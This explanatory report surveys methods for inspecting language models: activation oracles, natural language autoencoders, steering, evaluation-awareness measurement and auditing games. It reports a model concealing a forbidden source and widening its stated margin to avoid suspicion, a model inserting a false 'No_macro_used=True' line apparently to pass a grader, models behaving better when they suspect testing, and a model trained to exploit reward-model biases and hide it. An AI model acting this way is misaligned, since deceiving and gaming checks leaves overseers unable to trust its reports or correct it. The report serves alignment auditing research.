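A model's chain of thought takes almost no effort to read, and models can be very frank in it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a task in which the model was told not to read certain database records, but one of its searches was too broad and accidentally returned the answer. The model submitted this answer without disclosing its source and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion, reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

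On another task, the instructions prohibited macros. The model used them anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. Nothing it wrote mentioned a grader, but descriptions generated from its activations referred to a grader repeatedly and called the line a trick. Anthropic did not test whether these hidden thoughts about a grader influenced what the model wrote.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar gap in a toy experiment with Claude Opus 4.6. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number. The effect depended on small details of the prompt and apparently did not occur through the public API, so an outsider with ordinary access would probably have missed it.

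Some newer models can also control what they write while reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is among the most capable of this that the company has tested, and describes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

An inspector can also ask a model directly about its internal states. The answer may repeat phrases from the training data, express whatever training rewarded, or follow the wording of the question. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 varied questions about its circumstances, 54% of the replies began with "This is a question I". Mythos Preview's answers were less formulaic. The correlations between the emotions it expressed and the readings from probes for emotion concepts ranged from 0.18 to 0.46. Even at 0.46, one measure accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other.

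Researchers can test a model's introspection by injecting a known concept and comparing it with the model's report. They find a vector for a concept such as the ocean, add it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and ask the model whether it detects anything unusual. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found that models can sometimes name the injected concept, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues.

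Adding a vector that represents the ocean to a model's activations makes the model more likely to mention the ocean whatever the question, so naming the concept isn't enough to prove introspection. The evidence is better if the model reports something unusual before it has written anything about the ocean, and reports nothing unusual when researchers inject nothing. Even then, a model that can describe an injected concept might not be honest about a belief it has reason to hide.

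### Asking an activation oracle

An activation oracle is a second model that the inspector can question about the first model's activations. The inspector inserts an activation into the oracle's input, where the numbers for a word would normally go, and asks, for example, which language the text is in or whether the first model represents its situation as a test.

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. One dataset gets them from instructions earlier in a conversation. In one example, a user asks the assistant to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics in its next response. The oracle receives an activation from the conversation and learns to answer that the assistant engages the user with such paradoxes. Karvonen and colleagues, who introduced the term "activation oracle", found that oracles answer better if they are first trained on a more general task,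 such as reproducing the text an activation came from.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles for Opus 4.6, rewording a question changed the scores by as much as 10% in either direction. In one test, some oracles trained on two or three million passages ignored the question and tried to reproduce the preceding text. Others gave confident but invented answers. When asked why the model had responded as it did to a question about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. These oracles were trained with a simple recipe and one narrow dataset, so better ones are probably possible.

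A more lasting problem is that the question gives the oracle a hint. If an inspector asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can guess "yes" without finding anything in the activation. Asking the same question about activations where the answer should be "no" would expose some of this guessing. In February 2026, Anthropic tried activation oracles in its alignment assessment of Opus 4.6, along with attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features.

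### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. An NLA needs neither questions nor known answers, and the model under study stays unchanged.

The verbalizer has the same architecture as the original model. It receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation inserted in place of one token, and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor contains only the original model's layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the paragraphs, and a final learned step converts its internal state at the last token into a reconstructed activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

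L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's text, R(z) is the reconstruction, and E is the average over many activations and texts. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

A reconstructor that always returned the average activation, h̄, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.8 from h̄ and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.24, the score is 1 − 0.24/0.8, or 0.7.

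Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because the original model never encountered activations from its middle layers as input. They therefore began with a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" at each cut. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This usually gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4.

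Reinforcement learning then improved both models together. The verbalizer gets a higher reward when its text leads to a smaller reconstruction error. In the version for open models, it writes several descriptions of each activation. If three descriptions give errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes the first more likely and the third less likely. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from its warm start. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. The final scores ranged from 0.6 to 0.8.

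The method takes a lot of computation. For an open model with 27 billion weights, reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. The verbalizer also writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing each token of a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million tokens. Inspectors therefore have to choose which parts of a long transcript to read. The researchers published their code and several trained NLAs for open models. For a closed model, recorded activations would not be enough to train an NLA this way, because both halves start as copies of the model. The developer would have to share the weights or train and host the tool itself.

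### Why false text can give a good reconstruction

The loss does not require the text to be true or even readable. If the verbalizer consistently writes "Portugal" when a passage is about Peru, the reconstructor learns that "Portugal" means Peru and rebuilds the activation correctly, but a human reader gets the wrong country.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 project from the MATS research programme, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For the warm start, the researchers told Claude to make only false statements about each passage. When a passage described a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft originated in Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers compared the resulting NLA with one trained on Claude's normal guesses.

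| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged true after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged true after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended up reconstructing activations almost equally well, although one made about ten times as many true claims as the other. In the normal NLA, reinforcement learning improved reconstruction but made the text less accurate.

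The project offers two explanations. The reconstructor may have relied mostly on a few true words, since Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when told to lie. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each guess, which describes the end of the passage, reached 0.67. The false statements may also have been false in a consistent way that the reconstructor could learn to decode, as in the Portugal example.

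Training did remove text that carried no information. In one experiment, the researchers added the sentence "Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess, and it disappeared from the verbalizer's output within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. When they instead worked a love of Carthage into the guesses, it appeared in 9% of descriptions after 100 steps and in 0.6% after 200. Reinforcement learning thus seems good at removing useless statements, but it seems bad at correcting false ones that help the reconstruction.

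The verbalizer might also hide a code in its choice or order of words. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. These changes lowered the variance explained only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. A code that depended on exact wording would not survive paraphrasing or translation. Summarising the descriptions or removing their contradictions lowered the variance explained much more, but also removed real information.

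However, these tests can't detect false statements that have a consistent meaning. If a verbalizer always wrote "Portugal" to mean Peru, the reconstructor would still decode it as Peru after the text was translated into French. The results also depend on how the NLA was trained. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers began producing garbled text even as their reconstruction scores rose. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a critique from May 2026, attributes the absence of a code mainly to the penalty for drifting from the warm start, and warns that NLAs trained without that penalty may turn out differently.

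The same critique argues that the descriptions get their tone from the warm start. Opus 4.5 wrote the first examples after being prompted to imagine another model's thinking, and the verbalizer kept their style. A description's tone is therefore no evidence that the model has an inner monologue, even if the description sounds like one.

### Which statements to believe

Researchers use the term "confabulation" for a fluent claim that neither the activation nor the input supports. To measure how common confabulations are, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had a smaller Claude model check each claim the NLA made about the text. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about details. On a passage about Korean history, for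 example, the NLA correctly identified the subject but named a historical source that the passage never mentioned.

Claims that appear at several nearby tokens are more likely to be true than claims that appear once. But these repetitions are not independent, because neighbouring activations share much of their content and the same verbalizer describes them all. Five appearances of a claim are therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between five different methods.

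Another way to check a claim is to delete it and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. If it does, the claim probably conveyed something about the activation. On average, deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether any particular claim was true.

As reinforcement learning continued, the rate of false claims in Anthropic's NLAs stayed roughly flat and the quality of the writing declined. In the Qwen experiment, the share of true claims fell by almost two-thirds over training, possibly because the model and dataset were much smaller.

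Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading descriptions for their themes and confirming findings by other methods. Together with the evidence on confabulation, this suggests some rules for an inspector:

- Compare every claim about the input with the input itself.
- Look for themes, and ignore names, numbers and quotations that nothing else supports.
- Give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens.
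- Run the NLA on similar transcripts where the suspected thought should be absent.
- Treat what remains as a hypothesis and test it another way, as the researchers did with an attribution graph when Opus 4.6 reported 491 instead of 492.

*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* suggests that the inspector also ask whether any descriptions have influenced the model's training, because a model rewarded for activations with harmless descriptions could learn to produce such activations while continuing to behave badly. It also suggests asking which layer the NLA reads. In one model with a planted objective, descriptions from an NLA for a layer just before the midpoint mentioned the objective, but those from an NLA for a later layer mentioned only the resulting habits.

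Even an inspector who follows these rules doesn't know how often claims about a model's thoughts are false. The accuracy rates above cover only claims about the input, which anyone can check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran five tests in which they knew some of the information an activation should contain. Scores improved during training, though some gains were small, such as from 83% to 86% on a classification test. The researchers acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five, so the tests give little evidence about whether an NLA can reveal a thought that the input doesn't suggest.

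### A description that led to faulty training data

The best way around this problem is to find a description whose consequences someone can check. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a distressed user wrote in English in the middle of the night, mentioning vodka and a mother asleep in the next room, and the model replied in Russian.

The model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka", the obvious explanation, with "champagne". The descriptions had also mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was really Russian.

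They then examined five transcripts in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the NLA wasn't just naming foreign languages at random.

A model that keeps trying to infer a user's "real" language might have learned this from faulty training examples. The researchers suspected that someone had translated foreign-language prompts into English for the training data but left the responses in the original language. To predict such a response, a model would have to infer the original language from small clues in the English. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples.

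The case is persuasive because the descriptions led to a specific prediction about files the NLA had no access to. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would test more directly whether they caused the switches. An activation oracle might have been less useful, since nobody would have thought to ask it whether the model believed the user was secretly Russian. An outside inspector with the NLA but without the training data could have formed the same hypothesis, but would have needed the developer to check it.

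### Measuring awareness that models don't mention

NLAs have attracted most attention as a way to detect unverbalized evaluation awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 seven alignment and nine capability evaluations. They chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, generated a description at each token, and had a language model judge whether the description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one description did. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions checked.

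The measured rate exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its own text. Anthropic reports rates of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding. The rate was below 1% in conversations from users who had agreed to let the company train on their data.

The comparison with ordinary use is essential because each transcript gives the method many chances to make an error. If each description had a 0.1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, and the errors were independent, 4.9% of transcripts would count as aware. If the chance were 1%, the figure would be 39%. In a control set of 50 internal coding transcripts, two counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. The researchers took this 4% as an approximate noise level. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate could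 plausibly be from about 0.5% to 14%, so rates just above 5% are weak evidence of awareness.

The judge also counted some descriptions that named a benchmark or its format. A model may recognise a type of benchmark question without concluding that someone is testing it now. The 26% on SWE-bench is therefore harder to interpret than a description such as "this is a safety evaluation context", which appeared in a test of whether the model would use blackmail.

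Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect its belief and checked whether the measurements moved as expected:

- **Evaluations compared with real use.** Measured awareness was generally higher on evaluations.
- **Steering.** Adding a vector associated with being tested raised measured awareness on all six evaluations the researchers tried, and subtracting it lowered it.
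- **More realistic prompts.** They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

The steering result is partly guaranteed by the method, because the added vector becomes part of the activations that the verbalizer reads. A working verbalizer should therefore mention tests more often whether or not the model's beliefs have changed. The rewritten prompts avoid this problem, but they change the text, and an NLA that responded only to the style of exam questions would give the same result. Together, the three manipulations make it likely that the measurements are related to awareness, but they don't establish how closely.

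The measurements are also uncalibrated. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time, and counting 100 tokens instead of 50 would have produced a higher figure. The method can miss awareness that is plain in the model's text. In the blackmail test, it gave a lower rate than reading the text did, because the randomly chosen tokens seldom fell near the remark about being tested. Even descriptions of tokens next to the remark didn't mention a test. The researchers recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions.

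A test with a known answer would help most. The closest so far is by Donnelly and colleagues, and none of their tools passed it.

### Figures from Anthropic's system cards

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic applied the verbalizer to one token per turn, the colon just before the model's reply. The company first removed transcripts in which the scenario or system prompt mentioned evaluation. In the remaining audits, 83.0% of turns showed no awareness of being evaluated, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card, divides the 7.6% into 6.5% with only unverbalized awareness, 0.8% with only verbalized awareness and 0.3% with both.

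By these figures, the model mentioned a test in 1.1% of turns, and the verbalizer detected awareness in only about a quarter of those. The verbalizer may have missed the rest, or the model may have recognised the test only after it started to reply. Either way, reading one token per turn can miss much of the model's awareness.

False alarms seem to have been rare in ordinary use. Of about 2,700 turns from internal coding sessions, seven showed signs that the model thought it was being tested. But Anthropic cautions that the error rate could be higher in high-stakes conversations, which resemble the audits more closely. In one audit, the model played a shopping assistant on an illegal marketplace and refused to buy weapons-grade uranium. Its reply discussed nuclear proliferation without mentioning a test, but the verbalizer described a safety evaluation with an increasingly manipulative user.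 The model may have suspected a test, or the verbalizer may have been describing how contrived the scenario was. A separate probe for evaluation awareness was noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's results.

The issue persists in newer cards. In its June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic called the rates of evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading "significant, and not always verbalized". Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its risk assessment, the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

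According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic reported that 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached the company's threshold for awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% figure is not comparable with the 6.5% for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic changed both the unit and the definition.

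| Model | What the researchers examined | What counted as awareness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 50 random tokens per transcript | At least one description that refers to a test | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations |
| Mythos Preview | One token before each reply | A description that refers to a test, with no mention in the reply | 6.5% of turns |
| Mythos 5.2 | Whole transcripts, with several interpretability tools available | A score of at least 6 out of 10, meaning that awareness is linked to a concrete choice | 43% of transcripts |

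The newest definition is the most relevant to safety, because it covers only awareness that seems to have influenced what the model did. It also requires the most interpretation, because an investigator has to infer the influence from the readouts and a judge then has to score it. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Readers therefore can't tell whether the model behaved better in those 43% of transcripts than it would have if it had taken the situation to be real.

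## Changing internal states to test an explanation

An accurate description of a model's internal states may fail to explain what the model did. Suppose a probe can predict from the activations of a bank's loan model whether an applicant is a woman. The probe could work even if the model ignored gender when deciding. To find out whether the model uses this information, an inspector has to change it in the activations and see whether the approvals change.

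### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes part of an activation. If v is a direction of length 1, such as the one a probe has learned for gender, the inspector subtracts whatever lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Ablating the direction v = (1, 0) from the activation h = (3, 4) leaves (0, 4), and the model continues from this altered activation. If ablating the gender direction shrinks the gap in approval rates from 7 percentage points to 2, and ablating other directions leaves it at about 7, the model was probably using the gender direction.

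If the component along v normally lies between 8 and 12, setting it to 0 may disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to gender. Replacing it with its average, 10, removes the differences between applicants along v and keeps the activation closer to normal. An ablation that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because a second direction, such as one for first names, may hold the same information.

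Activation patching moves an activation from one run into another:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different answers, such as the Dallas and Oakland prompts.
2. Run the model on the Oakland prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Dallas prompt, but at one layer and position substitute the saved activation.
4. Compare the answer with those from the two ordinary runs.
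5. Repeat this at other layers and positions to find where the substitution matters.

Suppose the model scores "Austin" 4 points above "Sacramento" on the Dallas prompt and 3 points below it on the Oakland prompt. If one patch to the Dallas run leaves "Austin" 1 point below "Sacramento", it has shifted the score difference by 5 of the 7 points between the two runs, or 71%. Lindsey and colleagues did something similar when they replaced Texas with California, but they exchanged only the relevant features.

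Steering adds a vector:

h′ = h + αw

Here w sets the direction and α the strength. A common choice for w is the difference between activations on paired prompts, as in a difference-of-means probe. Anthropic used pairs such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". A negative α suppresses the concept but, unlike ablation, can reverse the sign of the component. For example, subtracting 5 from a component of 3 leaves −2, which may push the model towards the opposite concept instead of a neutral state.

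### Choosing a strength and checking the result

Steering has no effect when it is too weak and makes the model produce gibberish when it is too strong. Anthropic defines a strength of 1.0 as the average length of an activation at the model's middle layer. It steers at 0.1, which it found to be roughly the highest strength that kept garbled or otherwise odd outputs negligible.

Adding a perpendicular vector a tenth as long as an activation turns the activation by only about 6 degrees. But Anthropic adds its vectors at every layer, and the additions can build up because the residual stream is a running total. A strength of 0.1 at every layer may be a larger intervention than 0.5 at a single layer and token, so an inspector can learn little from a strength without knowing where the researchers applied it.

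Before relying on a steering result, an inspector should ask for four controls:

- Random vectors of equal size, to measure how much the behaviour changes when researchers disturb the model in any way at all.
- A range of strengths, both positive and negative. A real effect should usually grow with the strength and reverse with the sign, until the model starts to break down.
- A count of incoherent answers. A model that can no longer write sentences will also stop attempting blackmail.
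- Scores on unrelated tasks, since a steered model can write fluently and still have lost some of its abilities.

The choice of random vectors affects how strict the comparison is. In a model with 8,192 numbers per position, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 1/√8,192, or 0.01, with any particular direction the model uses. It may therefore affect nothing important and make the real vector look impressive by comparison. Anthropic's controls are stricter because they come from pairs of meaningful sentences, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station".

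The inspector also needs to know how many candidate vectors the researchers tried. Suppose they compare one candidate with 19 random vectors, and none of the 20 has any special effect. The candidate will still rank first 5% of the time. If they compare four such candidates with the same 19 random vectors, one of the four will rank first 17% of the time (4 out of 23).

### Steering with an edited description

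Natural language autoencoders can also produce steering vectors, because half of the tool turns text back into activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used vectors made this way to test whether descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations corresponded to anything that affected its output.

In the first experiment, the model completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme before writing the second line.

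The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They turned both versions into activations and took the difference, Δ. They then added Δ to the real activation at that one token, scaled to a fraction α of the activation's length:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

Using the difference has an advantage over using the edited activation itself, because errors that the tool makes in both reconstructions cancel out.

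Steering succeeded roughly half the time. At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model no longer ended the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But fewer than 80% of its completions ended in either word, because some partly broke down, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The edit evidently removed the old plan more reliably than it introduced a new one.

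The researchers also tried replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, possibly because they used the wrong layer or because the plan was spread over several tokens. It consistently made the older Claude 3.5 Haiku produce "mouse", but for that model they used a tool trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. An inspector who tried only this replacement on Opus could have wrongly concluded that the description was irrelevant.

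Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the rhyme experiment. The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector may have made the model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had planned anything.

Their second experiment avoided this problem. It used the prompt in which a user asks for an odd number while a formula in the system prompt rewards even ones. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, giving phrases such as "even is penalized". They made a vector from five such edits, added it at the final character of the formula, and repeated the process ten times with new descriptions. The model gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

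This edit did not mention odd numbers, so the vector is unlikely to have worked by promoting particular words. The result is also some evidence against the worry that a verbalizer might use words with meanings other than their usual ones, such as "Portugal" for Peru. If "penalty" had stood for something else in the verbalizer's output, we would have no reason to expect the edit to change the model's behaviour in the direction an English reader would predict.

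However, the behaviour was already fragile, and changing the size of the reward in the formula was enough to shift it. A model this close to switching may respond to many disturbances, so the evidence for the explanation comes mainly from the comparison with a random vector. A stricter control would use the same tool to make an unrelated edit to the same descriptions, such as changing "even is rewarded" to "the system prompt is short".

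### Making a model less aware of a test

Interventions can also show whether recognising a test makes a model behave better, which measuring awareness alone cannot show. The simplest interventions edit the model's text. In the o3 experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI, removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert actions by 11 percentage points, but inserting them lowered it by only about 6 points.

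The two comparisons started from different rates, 13.2% and 24.5%, presumably because o3 had already mentioned a test in the first set of transcripts and not in the second. If so, removing the remarks accounts for almost all of the difference between the two sets, while inserting them accounts for only about half. A remark someone else wrote into the reasoning may influence the model less than a conclusion it reached itself. The edits also leave the prompt unchanged, so o3 could still have recognised the test without saying so. Deleting an equally long remark about something else would show how much of the effect came from deleting text, regardless of what it said.

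Steering can change a model's awareness of being tested even when that awareness never appears in its text. For the system card of Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed four vectors related to evaluation awareness, one at a time, and repeated its safety tests. In the automated audits, where another model plays the user and tries to provoke bad behaviour, suppressing one of the vectors made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. That vector came from contrasting an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" with an AI simply having a conversation. The other three vectors and the random controls had much smaller effects.

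One of four candidates could stand out by luck, but that is less likely here because this vector also reduced remarks about testing, as a vector for test awareness should.

Most of the increase came from the model helping users with harmful requests and obeying harmful system prompts. Unprompted deception and attempts at self-preservation rose less. In separate tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, the rate of misbehaviour stayed near zero under every vector. Accuracy on two sets of biology questions didn't change significantly. Anthropic used these questions to check whether the model was hiding its abilities, but the results also suggest that steering at this strength didn't damage its knowledge.

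Anthropic offers two interpretations of the increase. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than its test results suggest. Or considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in real use as well as in tests, so suppressing the vector removes a safeguard that normally works. An inspector could compare these interpretations by applying the same steering to real harmful requests where the model shows little sign of test awareness. If it became more compliant there too, the vector would probably be affecting how it recognises misuse, and the tests might not overstate its safety.

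The near-zero rate of blackmail is also weaker evidence than it looks, because steering did not remove all of the model's awareness that it was being tested. Anthropic checked the blackmail transcripts with an activation oracle, using the same 50-token counting rule as in the autoencoder experiments. Steering almost eliminated remarks about testing. It also reduced the unverbalized awareness that the oracle detected, but the level stayed fairly high. The true level is uncertain, because the natural language autoencoder detected awareness in this test less often than a reader of the text did. If the oracle is right, the experiment doesn't show what the model would do if it believed the scenario was real.

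Anthropic also ran nine alignment evaluations at several steering strengths. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found almost no awareness in six of them, even without steering, so a flat result on those six is not evidence about the effect of awareness. In the other three, both verbalized and unverbalized awareness fell steadily as the suppression grew stronger.

Anthropic built three new vectors for Claude Mythos Preview, from prompts about an agent that recognises a test, an agent whose outputs someone is monitoring, and an agent that behaves differently when observed. Suppressing any of them moderately increased misaligned behaviour, again mostly cooperation with misuse. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 even after steering. Anthropic ran these experiments on an early version of the model, so they don't directly cover the released version.

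Anthropic also reports that the steered Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. This helps put the steered model's misbehavior in context, but only Mythos Preview had its awareness of being tested reduced. Steering all three would show which behaves best when it is less likely to suspect a test.

The technology website allthings.how reports that suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.7 increased deceptive behaviour more than in earlier models, and that Anthropic released the model without fully resolving the question. Fewer than 1% of transcripts in the ordinary audit mentioned evaluation, so someone who read only the transcripts would have had little reason to expect the increase.

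### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

These experiments needed only a measurable shift in behaviour. Steering a model reliably towards a chosen result is harder. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared several steering methods on two small open Gemma models, using 500 concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Each method had to make the model include a given concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 on whether they contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

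The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a rating of 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 3/(1/2 + 1 + 1), or 1.2, while ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 strengths on five instructions and tested the best strength on five other instructions, so that a strength that did well by luck would not inflate the result.

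They also measured how well most of the methods could detect the concept in text. These are averages over both models and two layers in each:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and to steer | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference of means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
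| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |

The bottom row shows that a successful probe is not in itself an explanation. The probe's direction was among the best for detecting a concept but among the worst for producing it. Sparse autoencoder features show the same gap. When Wu and colleagues picked the feature that best detected each concept in labelled examples, instead of relying on the feature's label, detection improved from 0.70 to 0.92, but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.16.

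With every steering method, the model followed instructions less well as the steering strength increased. At the earlier layers, too much strength even made the concept itself less evident in the answers.

Better selection can improve the results for autoencoder features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to choose and label features, and came close to the benchmark's LoRA score. That is a large improvement, though LoRA scored well below prompting in the original comparison. They also found that features chosen only for interpretability had a surprisingly strong effect on the concepts in their labels. Bad labels therefore probably caused some of the poor results from 2025, a possibility that Wu and colleagues had raised. If a feature does not have the steering effect its label describes, an inspector should suspect the label before concluding that the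 feature has no effect.

Prompting's high score doesn't make it a substitute for steering in an inspection. An inspector could tell a model that its situation is real, but that sentence becomes part of the model's input, and a model already checking for tests might treat it as evidence of one. A prompt also changes many internal states at once, so it can't show which of them mattered. Steering is more selective, though it falls well short of controllability in the engineer's sense. The benchmark also doesn't measure how useful steering is for finding hidden behaviours, which is what AuditBench was built to test.

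### From the steered model to the deployed one

Customers do not normally use the steered model. Steering may produce activations that no real prompt would, and the resulting behaviour may never occur in practice. If suppressing awareness raises misbehaviour from 2% to 6% while random vectors leave it at 2%, the inspector can conclude that the model can behave worse when that part of its internal state changes, but not that it misbehaves 6% of the time in real use.

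Steering would bring the tested model closer to its state in real use if the strength were set using real conversations. Suppose activations score 5 on average along the awareness vector during tests and 1 in real conversations. Subtracting 4 would give the tested model a typical real-world score, but subtracting 10 would give it a score of −5, which it may never have in use. To choose the amount, the inspector would need the average score from real conversations, which the developer may have to compute itself to protect its customers' privacy.

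A second check is to make the test more realistic without editing the activations. If this increases the same misbehaviour as steering does, the effect is less likely to be an artefact of the added vector. If only steering increases it, the rewritten test may still be recognisable as a test, or the vector may be changing something besides awareness of being tested.

A developer can also steer the model that customers use. In June 2026, Anthropic planned to limit how much Claude Fable 5 would help with developing frontier language models. Willison (2026) quotes the company as listing steering vectors, modified prompts and efficient fine-tuning among its possible methods, and as saying that users would not see these safeguards. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, a commentary on the release, reports that after strong criticism, Anthropic changed the plan within 48 hours. Requests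 that trigger the safeguard now go visibly to another model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Steering of this kind does not change the weights file or its hash, so an inspector who has confirmed that the weights are the right ones still has to ask whether the public service adds vectors while the model runs, and on which requests.

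## Testing inspection methods on models with planted behaviours

An inspector who searches a model and finds nothing can't tell whether the model has no problem or the search missed one. Researchers can measure how often searches fail by planting a behaviour in a model through training, giving the model to inspectors who don't know what the behaviour is, and counting how often they find it. Many researchers call such a model a "model organism", after the flies and mice that biologists study, and call the exercise an auditing game.

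A typical game has seven steps:

1. Choose a behaviour and an ordinary model to start from.
2. Train the behaviour into the model, using either conversations that display it or documents that describe it.
3. Check that the model shows the behaviour where it should and rarely elsewhere.
4. Train the model not to confess when someone asks.
5. Add some harmless models, so that inspectors who accuse every model get a bad score.
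6. Fix the inspectors' access, time and standard of success in advance.
7. Compare the inspectors' results with and without the tool under test.

Games with human inspectors produce very few data points. If three out of four teams succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 99%.

### The model with 52 invented biases

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a 2025 Anthropic study. Marks and colleagues planted an objective related to reward models, which developers use to score a model's answers during training. A model in training may learn to exploit flaws in the reward model instead of giving better answers.

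According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the game, Marks and colleagues built the model from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained it on documents about a fictional University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as a dislike of answers that tell users to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

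The other five biases tested whether the model had learned to seek high scores from reward models or had merely picked up 47 habits. Its training data only described these five, so it should exploit them only if it had learned the general aim. An open copy of the model, described below, passed this test.

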